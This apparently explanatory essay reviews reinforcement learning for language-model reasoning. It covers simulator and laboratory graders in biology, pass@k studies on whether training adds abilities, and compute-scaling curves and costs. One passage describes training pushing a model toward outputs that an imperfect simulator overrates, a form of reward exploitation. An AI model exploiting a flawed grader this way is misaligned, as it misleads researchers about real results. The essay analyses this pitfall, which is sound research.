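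A similar method works for plain questions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes OwkinZero, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on questions such as whether a drug could act on a given protein. Another survey, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), reports that models with 8 and 32 billion weights trained on a mixture of biological tasks did significantly better than models that specialized in one. Skills seem to carry over at least between related biological questions, which would let a company get more out of each data set.

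Past experiments can be used to grade a model only on the questions they tested, so a model that proposed a gene or drug outside the original screen would get no score. SciDisco's data-analysis tasks have the same limit because they use existing data sets. Experimental results are also noisy, so a model that predicts a screen perfectly has learned to predict its false positives too.

*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) avoids the second problem by using synthetic data. A real biobank holds genetic and medical records from many people, and researchers search it for genes whose proteins might make good drug targets. *DrugTargetWorld* simulates a biobank, so its developers know which genes cause disease and can tell whether an agent has found a cause or only a correlation. Current agents can do most of the individual analyses, but they do not yet reliably make the judgments needed to turn them into well-supported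 claims about causes. The developers offer the score as a reward for training agents to make these judgments. The model would learn to reason about a simulated population without training on any experiments, and the value of that skill would depend on how closely the simulated diseases behave like real ones.

### Simulated cells as graders

A simulator of real cells can also score experiments that nobody has done. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization that funds biological research, used one to train a language model called rBio. It did so, according to Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, because answers in biology, unlike those in arithmetic, vary in how certain they are.

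*rbio1* (2025) describes three sources of reward: real experiments, predictions from models of cells, and existing biological knowledge. The second works roughly as follows.

1. The training software asks whether switching off one gene would change the activity of another in a certain kind of cell.
2. The language model, which has 3 billion weights, reasons about the question and answers it several times.
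3. A cell model estimates the probability that the second gene's activity would change, and the grader uses this estimate to score each answer.
4. GRPO updates the language model's weights.

The cell models included TranscriptFormer, which was trained on data from 112 million cells of 12 species, according to VentureBeat's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's rBio uses virtual cells to train AI*. Trained this way, rBio got the best results so far on PerturbQA, a test of questions like the one in the first step. rBio's developers call it a proof of concept that simulations can replace new experiments in training. The training still depended indirectly on experiments, because the simulations came from models trained on measurements of real cells.

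Suppose the simulator puts the probability of a change at 0.8. To reflect this uncertainty, the grader could give 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", instead of 1 and 0. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 produce exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0, and so would 0.51 and 0.49. A developer who wants a doubtful answer to count for less has to leave out the division or weight the questions separately.

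The simulator's accuracy is the larger question. *CellGemma* (Azizi and Barral, 2026) announced Google's successor to C2S-Scale on December 1. The model, trained on more than 564 million cell states, predicts how human cells respond to treatments. Its input includes a cell's 1,000 most active genes, the treatment, and the average effect of treatments in the same data set, and it predicts how the cell's response will differ from that average. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the model's results on data held out of training. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes in gene activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The baseline predicts the average effect every time.

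| Test | CellGemma | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe data, new drug and new cell line | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Norman data, new pairs of familiar genes | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Tahoe data, new drug | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| TISCH data on tumours, new study | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| L1000 data, new cell line | 0.15 | 0.13 |

CellGemma beat the baseline on all 32 of Google's tests, but its accuracy varied widely. Its predictions accounted for about 58% of the variation in the best case and 2% in the worst, as measured by the squared correlation. Much of the best score comes from effects that many drugs share, since the baseline alone reaches a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. On the tumour data, which are the most relevant to patients, CellGemma's predictions accounted for about 8%.

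Using such a simulator as a grader would also make it less accurate in practice, because training pushes a model towards whatever the simulator rates most highly. Suppose its ratings of drugs had a correlation of 0.56 with the drugs' real effects. A drug that it rated 3 standard deviations above average would really be only about 0.56 × 3 ≈ 1.7 above, in a typical case. With a correlation of 0.15, the real figure would be about 0.45. The highest ratings go disproportionately to drugs that the simulator overrates, and these are the ones the model would learn to propose. (The correlations in the table compare genes within one treatment, so a developer would have to measure the correlation across drugs separately.)

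### Predictions tested on real cells

Occasional experiments can show whether a simulator has gone wrong. Google has run such experiments twice, and the second test came closer to what a patient needs. It concerned CAR T cells, which are T cells engineered to attack a particular marker. These work well against some blood cancers but less well against solid tumours, partly because many tumour cells carry too little of the marker.

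A separate group had already used AI to choose a marker called GPNMB. *AI-driven discovery of GPNMB CAR T cells as a multi-cancer therapy* reports that CAR T cells targeting GPNMB were active in several mouse models of cancer. Penn Medicine, whose researchers took part, says the team will keep refining the therapy for possible clinical trials. *With GPNMB, CAR T makes further inroads in solid tumors* (Breindl, 2026) reports that two other journals had published laboratory and early clinical data on GPNMB as a target by July 2026.

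Google then used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make tumour cells carry more GPNMB. *New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the search took more than a million simulations and covered nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs. In the laboratory, the researchers tested the leading drugs on thyroid cancer cells with little or no detectable GPNMB, and several drugs raised the level. CAR T cells alone had failed to eliminate these tumour cells, but they succeeded when the tumour cells were first treated with the drugs.

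Whether tumour cells die is a better measure of success than how bright a marker is, and a fluorescent compound is less likely to produce a false positive, but it is still a result in a dish. The treatment would also have to spare healthy cells, and a drug that raises GPNMB on tumours might raise it elsewhere in the body.

According to the published accounts, the experiments in both of Google's projects tested the model's output but did not train the model. Rizvi and colleagues had used GRPO to improve C2S-Scale's predictions of how cells respond to treatments, but with existing data and months before Google reported the silmitasertib result. To turn experiments like these into training data, a company would need the failures as well as the successes, and an announcement that several drugs worked does not include the failure rate.

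### Laboratories as environments

An automated laboratory could supply both kinds of result in large numbers. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a target molecule. The classical method starts with 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion random strands and keeps the ones that bind. The agents instead propose about 1,000 strands per round, and the laboratory measures how each performs.

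The experiment also revealed a false success of the repeating kind. Tests against several targets showed that many of the strands contained patterns that bind to almost anything. A grader that measured only binding to the intended target would have rewarded these strands. The agents identified the problem from the raw sequencing data and switched to other families of structures, which made the binding selective again. They used the results to design the next round, but the underlying model's weights did not change.

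Kourabi and Patel describe a similar demonstration in which OpenAI set up basic robots to do the laboratory work. They say that GPT-5 then proposed changes to a protocol, received the results and used them to guide its next proposal, with no person involved. They also describe a startup, Medra, that plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and intends to sell the data to companies that train models.

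Rohan Pandey of Periodic Labs, a startup that works on materials and physics, makes the most direct case for training on laboratory results. *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (Pandey, 2025) calls the company's autonomous laboratory "the highest value RL environment". Pandey argues that AI research depends on computing power and energy, so AI can speed up its own progress most by discovering better materials for both. Pandey's example is a search for a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) that works at a higher temperature than existing ones.

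1. Developers continue a language model's pretraining on terabytes of data from condensed-matter physics.
2. The model proposes a material.
3. A simulator gives a quick estimate, or robots make the material and measure its critical temperature, below which it superconducts.
4. The reward rises with the critical temperature, and the training algorithm updates the weights.

In this plan, the model would learn from the experiments. Kourabi and Patel add that a company with its own laboratory has a record of everything that failed and knows exactly what went into each experiment, which published papers do not always report. Pandey, an employee, concludes in a recruiting post that verification makes physics as suitable for this kind of training as mathematics or coding. The post described a plan and gave no results.

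The plan suits superconductor research better than cancer research. Critical temperature is the property researchers want to improve, and a laboratory can measure it directly on a small sample. It is also a number, so the score can show how large an improvement is. A similar laboratory for cancer could measure how a drug affects cells, but the result would still be several unreliable steps away from a benefit to patients.

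*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between biomedicine and mathematics. In biomedicine, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative", and AI systems have to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but the evidence that AI can revise its hypotheses after an experiment is still often anecdotal.

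A partly informative test, such as the noisy screen in the example, can contribute little information. If 1% of hypotheses are true, a perfect check would supply about 0.081 bits per hypothesis. The screen supplies about 0.027 bits, a third as much. At $500 per test, one bit of information about cells in a dish would cost almost $19,000.

This rules out training on experiments at the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but not training on a single well-chosen problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set records in mathematics with 50 rounds of 512 attempts each. A laboratory that can test 1,000 designs per round could handle that number, and at one week per round, the run would take about a year. The problem would need a result that a machine can measure quickly and that researchers want, such as a strand of DNA that binds to only one target. Zitnik and colleagues envisage a slower collaboration for biomedical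 research in general, in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

Faster searching will not remove the need for experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

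A program could easily score candidates like this one by how closely their DNA resembles that of known systems. Training on that score would produce more candidates, but they would probably look increasingly like the known systems. To find out what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them and test one possible function after another, and they have no test for a function nobody has thought of.

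## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes old ones reliable

Even with good graders for mathematics and cancer research, reinforcement learning may only teach a model to solve regularly what it already solved occasionally, because it strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. If so, a company that built more environments would get a cheaper and more dependable model, but that model still couldn't solve the open problems that its base model never solves. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and comparing which problems it ever solves.

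### Measuring what a model can solve at all

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number n, count the successes c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model makes 10 attempts and 2 succeed, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

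Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training makes it very good at one and hopeless at the other.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts. Which is more useful depends on how many attempts the grader can check. A mathematician with a proof assistant can run the base model 100 times and keep the attempts that pass, and will probably get both answers. A cancer researcher who can test only one hypothesis is better off with the trained model.

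### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts at some competition problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

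They also followed a model with 7 billion weights through one training run.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came from continuing to train after most of the gain in pass@1.

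On the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods help a model find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the upper limit. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could go further, and suggest trying larger scale, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction. In their data, the base model does not always overtake the trained models as the number of attempts increases. On the MATH-500 test, models trained with six different algorithms all scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts.

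These results suggest that if a company built more competition problems and used them in the same way, its model would mainly need fewer attempts at problems it can already solve. Imitation did better in one respect, since a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k. But a company that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to imitate.

### How few choices the training changes

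In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions and recorded which token the same model, after reinforcement learning, ranked highest at each position. The two models' choices differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model's prediction was uncertain. When they differed, the trained model's choice was typically the base model's second-ranked token. When the researchers substituted the trained model's token at every disagreement, the base model became exactly as accurate as the trained one.

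That exact match was guaranteed. Both models always chose their most probable token in this test, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer. The test does show how few corrections this takes.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative version, in which the base model kept choosing tokens partly at random wherever the two models agreed. On 120 AIME problems, taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise it to 13.2%. Using the base model's most probable token at the disagreements, after the same opening, gave 14.7%, so most of the gain depended on the trained model's particular choices. The mixture also kept more of the base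 model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, it has to run both models at every step.

Changing a small share of tokens can still change a response greatly. Responses with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices. If only 20 of these matter, and the base model would make each one independently 30% of the time, it would make all 20 about once in 29 billion attempts. In practice, it would never produce the whole solution, even though it would often make each choice on its own.

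Akgül and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that training only selects among paths the model can already produce, and that this selection doesn't require reinforcement learning. Their substitute, ReasonMaxxer, uses few resources and works in three steps.

1. The base model makes 20 attempts at each problem in a pool of 150, and the software keeps 50 problems that had both successes and failures.
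2. The software marks the positions in these 1,000 attempts where the base model was most uncertain.
3. Training makes the token at a marked position more likely if the attempt succeeded and less likely if it failed. Elsewhere it holds the model to its original behaviour. The only weights that change are in a small add-on, less than 1% of the model's size.

This raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2% and cost about $5. Two versions of the same model trained by reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the substitute keeps rare solutions.

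If ReasonMaxxer works as well on leading models, a company needs far fewer tasks that its model already solves sometimes, and can spend the money on harder ones. ReasonMaxxer doesn't help with those harder tasks, because it still needs a grader and its first step discards every problem on which all the attempts fail.

### Where the lost solutions go

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied the narrowing with a puzzle for which a program can list every solution. The player combines a few numbers, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9, to reach a target, such as 24. Zhou and Li trained a model with 3 billion weights and tested it during training.

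| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% |

The final model could solve more puzzles than the base model but fewer than the model at step 50. The early rise came at least partly from learning to write answers in the required format, which the base model managed less than 3% of the time. Whether researchers conclude that training widened or narrowed the range of problems a model can solve can therefore depend on which earlier version they compare it with.

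The final model could still complete many of the solutions it no longer found by itself. It had stopped trying certain openings, such as starting with "4 ×". On openings it seldom chose, it reached a solution 1.8% of the time by itself and 21.2% of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the opening. They also blended part of the final model's weights with those from step 50, which increased the share of valid solutions it found by 37% without lowering pass@1. A developer who keeps early versions of a model may therefore recover some of the lost variety without buying new tasks.

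### Longer training on less familiar tasks

Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers thoroughly. ProRL, a 2025 project involving Nvidia researchers, aimed to show that reinforcement learning can do more on other kinds of tasks. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. To prevent learning from stalling, it skipped tasks on which every attempt got the same score and kept the model close to a reference copy, which it replaced periodically.

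Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its result in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They found some support for ProRL's claim. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead of the original even with the largest number of attempts. On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, however, training had only improved reliability. The success rate on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model had a higher success rate than the original on one attempt (28% against 4%) but a lower one with 1,024 attempts (30% against 40%).

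Across 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that its base model never did, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two runs of the same model would also give different results on questions it can barely solve. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that models have more to learn where pretraining left gaps.

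*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the model's "edge of competence", meaning hard but not out of reach. A company that accepts this finding should prefer unfamiliar kinds of work to more competition problems, and adjust the difficulty as the model improves. An open conjecture fits both conditions poorly, because pretraining covers mathematics heavily and the conjecture is well beyond what the model can do.

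### Worked solutions for a few hard problems

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a much larger expansion of reasoning capacity. Their method expands it over three rounds, repeating the same steps in each.

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem. The software sorts the problems into five levels by how many attempts the model needed before its first success. The top level holds those it never solved.
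2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from the top two levels, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, on a range of levels chosen so that enough problems have some successes.

The researchers tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Between them, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The method made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved at the end, so the models must have lost the ability to solve 38 others. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points, though one model rose by about 14 points and another fell by about 15.

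It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge and Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with imitation alone. Some base models also scored surprisingly low. One that DeepSeek had built for long mathematical reasoning solved only 17% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts. A tight limit on response length could explain this. If so, a model that only learned to finish sooner would appear to have gained a new ability.

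Other evidence on imitation is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate solutions and another with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems. The number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts stayed the same or rose on all six tests after imitation, but fell on four after reinforcement learning. Imitation did harm in an experiment with a search agent.

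If the expansion holds up, a company can cheaply use environments that are slightly too hard by having someone solve a few dozen problems, after which training can continue without help.

### An agent that has to search

In a task with several rounds of interaction, each step can depend on what the last one found. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight model that could search a small collection of paragraphs up to five times. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. For example, the model must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality.

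On 100 such questions, the untrained model did slightly better with one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. With 64 attempts the trained model led 81% to 77%, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. It had gained five questions that the untrained model missed and lost one that the untrained model solved. This could easily be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least five times in six tosses about 11% of the time. On 100 questions with two independent searches, the trained model again gained five and lost one. At least ten gains in the combined twelve would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, but the result comes from a single small model trained on 200 questions.

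The trained agent got better at turning what it found into a correct answer, but it did not learn to make longer chains of searches. A copy trained to imitate 200 expert searches solved only 73% of the sequential questions, and its searches became much less varied. Zhai and colleagues also tested the agent on mathematics, which they had left out of training. It solved three problems it had failed before training, but failed three it had previously solved. A company that wants better research agents therefore has some reason to build tasks with dependent steps, but little reason to expect a benefit in unrelated fields.

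The four comparisons give very different balances of gains and losses.

| Training | Attempts per question | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on mathematics (Yue and colleagues, 2024 AIME) | Up to 1,024 | 0 | 4 |
| Longer and more varied (Wu and colleagues, testing ProRL) | 1,024 to 16,384 | 48 | 175 |
| With a search tool (Zhai and colleagues) | 64 | 10 | 2 |
| With worked solutions (Cai and colleagues) | 256 | 226 | 38 |

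### What a large k can hide

A model with enough attempts will get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly find it in 8,192. Luck also helps the base model more, because its answers vary more. Wu and colleagues report that the base model beat ProRL's first version by 93.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME at 8,192 attempts, but for these reasons the comparison deserves little weight.

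Lucky guesses don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the models rarely solved. After excluding problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. They saw the same crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

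Model size may matter more. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most used far smaller ones. ProRL's second version could no longer solve about 7% of the questions that its base model could, whereas two models with 14 billion weights lost only about 1%. The models also differed in their training, but the trend suggests that narrowing may be a minor problem for the leading models. There is little evidence here that those models gain much, since the two larger models solved only 8 and 16 questions that their base models couldn't.

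The objection that training was too short is weaker. In the runs that researchers tracked step by step, more training usually made the narrowing worse. Even after ProRL's much longer run, the questions the model could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve. What the model practised on seems to have mattered more than how long it practised.

It is also unclear what counts as a new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a proof that this kind of training can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so "never" can only mean "not within a realistic number of attempts". If training raises a pass rate from one in a trillion to 1%, the ability is new for anyone using the model, even though the base model could in theory have found the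 solution.

The most important test would use open problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came close when they found that training beat repeated attempts alone on three unsolved mathematical problems, but they did not isolate the effect of changing the weights. Nobody outside the companies behind the famous proofs of 2026 knows how the base models would have done with the same number of attempts.

### When reliability amounts to a new ability

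Most benchmark problems are short, but any difference in reliability compounds over a long project. If a project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing the project is its success rate on one step raised to the 50th power.

| Success rate on each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.00000007% |
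| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

A pass@10 test on single steps would not distinguish these two models, because both would score almost 100%. On the 200-step project, the less reliable model would need about a billion attempts for an even chance of one success, and the more reliable one would need five. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would therefore have made the project feasible.

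This is the best reason to build long tasks even if Yue and colleagues are right about short ones, though it is stronger in some fields than in others. If a program can check each step as it is made, the less reliable model can repeat failed steps and would finish 50 steps in about 56 tries. Programming and formal proof partly allow this, although Lean can confirm only that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. In cancer research, a mistake in the analysis may stay hidden until an experiment fails months later, so getting each step right the first time matters more.

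Reliability helps much less if the project depends on one unlikely idea. Suppose a project has 49 routine steps and one step that the model gets right only once in a million attempts. Raising its success rate on each routine step from 90% to 99% improves its chance of completing the project about a hundredfold, from one in 175 million to one in 1.6 million, but it would still almost never succeed during training. A company with such a problem would gain more from tasks that make the unlikely step more common, such as solved problems that required a similar idea, than from more practice on the other 49.

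## Whether the highest level of ability rises as fast as costs fall

The fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance, such as 75% on a science test, is a separate trend from the rise in the best performance that any model reaches at any cost. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, costs could keep falling for years while the hardest problem a model can solve barely changes. A company that builds environments for open problems cares mainly about the rise in the best performance.

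### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the cost of running AI models on tests changed from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a test by the price per token at the time. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on the science test GPQA Diamond and nearly twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. They also estimated a fall of about fivefold a year for programming, but from so few models that the cost may not have fallen at all. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

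The cost of matching an existing score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. Suppose the price of inference (running a trained model) falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference as the old one. Matching the old score then costs a tenth of what it did originally, and reaching the better score costs ten times that original amount.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a newer paper, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

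Some of the rise in scores came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and programming. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it can improve results in those fields without directly making the model more expensive to run.

Falling costs can also make harder problems solvable within a budget, if checking is cheap. If each attempt costs $1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an even chance of solving the problem costs about $693,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, that would drop to $693 after three years, and a mathematician with a fast proof checker could reasonably try the problem. A cancer researcher who needed a $500 laboratory test for each attempt would still have to pay almost $350 million for the tests.

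### A training curve with a ceiling

Training has a similar split between how quickly a model improves and how far it can go. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe both with one curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the model's average pass rate after an amount C of computing, and R₀ is its pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited computing. C_mid is the amount of computing that produces half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The equation assumes the base model and training data stay the same.

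Suppose two training recipes both start from R₀ = 0 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half of it at C = 1. The second has a ceiling of 0.7 but reaches half of it only at C = 10.

| Computing (C) | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

A developer who compared them in a short trial would choose the first, which is worse for any run longer than 53 units.

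Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for such differences, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights and mathematics problems that a program could grade. Every 100 rounds, they tested the model on 1,000 problems left out of training, with 16 attempts at each. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Based on three repeats of one recipe, they treated differences in the ceiling of less than about 0.02 as noise. The table gives the fitted values for their final recipe, ScaleRL, and four variations on it.

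| Version | Half of the gain (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Much larger model | 4,242 | 0.710 |
| Coding tasks added, scored on mathematics | 2,896 | 0.595 |

Longer attempts and larger batches slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as in the second recipe in the example. The larger model had by far the highest ceiling and matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

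Two technical changes also raised the ceiling when the researchers added them to an early version of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different update formula gave a higher ceiling than the one from *DAPO*. Khatri and colleagues say that other choices, such as how to average over attempts, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalize long answers, mainly affect speed. They say the same of the choice of practice problems and the method for using attempts by slightly older versions of the model, but elsewhere report that each raised the ceiling. After they combined all the best choices, undoing any one of those they tested left the ceiling about the same and mostly made training less efficient.

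The experiments provide little evidence about new environments, because the equation holds the training data fixed. The closest test is the run with added coding tasks. Its ceiling in mathematics was 0.015 lower, which is within the noise, so the added tasks had no clear effect on mathematics. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data and the quality of graders among the factors that can raise a ceiling, and classes most details of the algorithm as affecting speed. It also classes numerical precision as affecting speed, despite the jump in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so researchers have not settled which choices affect the ceiling and which affect speed.

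The curve shows the success rate on single attempts, so a higher ceiling may mean only that the model has become more reliable, not that it can solve harder problems.

### How hard the ceiling is to see

The estimated ceiling depends on which type of curve researchers fit. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first half of their longest run. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The actual curve flattened near 0.65, as their S-shaped curve had predicted.

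*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that researchers cannot reliably identify the ceiling unless a run is long enough to reach the plateau. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 rounds, the S-shaped curve fitted the results almost as well as a curve with no ceiling, which adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in computing. The researchers then continued to round 350, nearly doubling the computing. The copy trained only on mathematics kept closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the other began to level off.

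Their predictions were also more reliable in mathematics than in coding and planning. A company can therefore forecast roughly how much the next doubling of its computing will improve performance in a field where it has good graders. But it can't tell from a short run where performance will eventually plateau, and noisy scores, such as those from a laboratory screen, would make the plateau even harder to predict.

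### Ten thousand times more training

Toby Ord thinks further gains from reinforcement learning will soon cost too much, partly because each attempt provides so little information. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* begins with two charts OpenAI published when it announced o1. One shows the model's AIME score rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the amount of inference. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but each chart covers about a hundredfold increase.

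1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.
2. A hundredfold increase in training raised it from about 33% to about 66%, which is roughly half the slope.
3. With half the slope, training needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain.
4. Matching 100 times more inference, which is two tenfold increases, therefore takes four tenfold increases in training, or 10,000 times more.

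Ord finds the same pattern in later models. OpenAI's combined training curve for o1 and o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in training. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

A tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning was good value while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, so ten times more would have raised the total by only about a third. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord concluded in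 October 2025 that companies could perhaps afford one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses a model.

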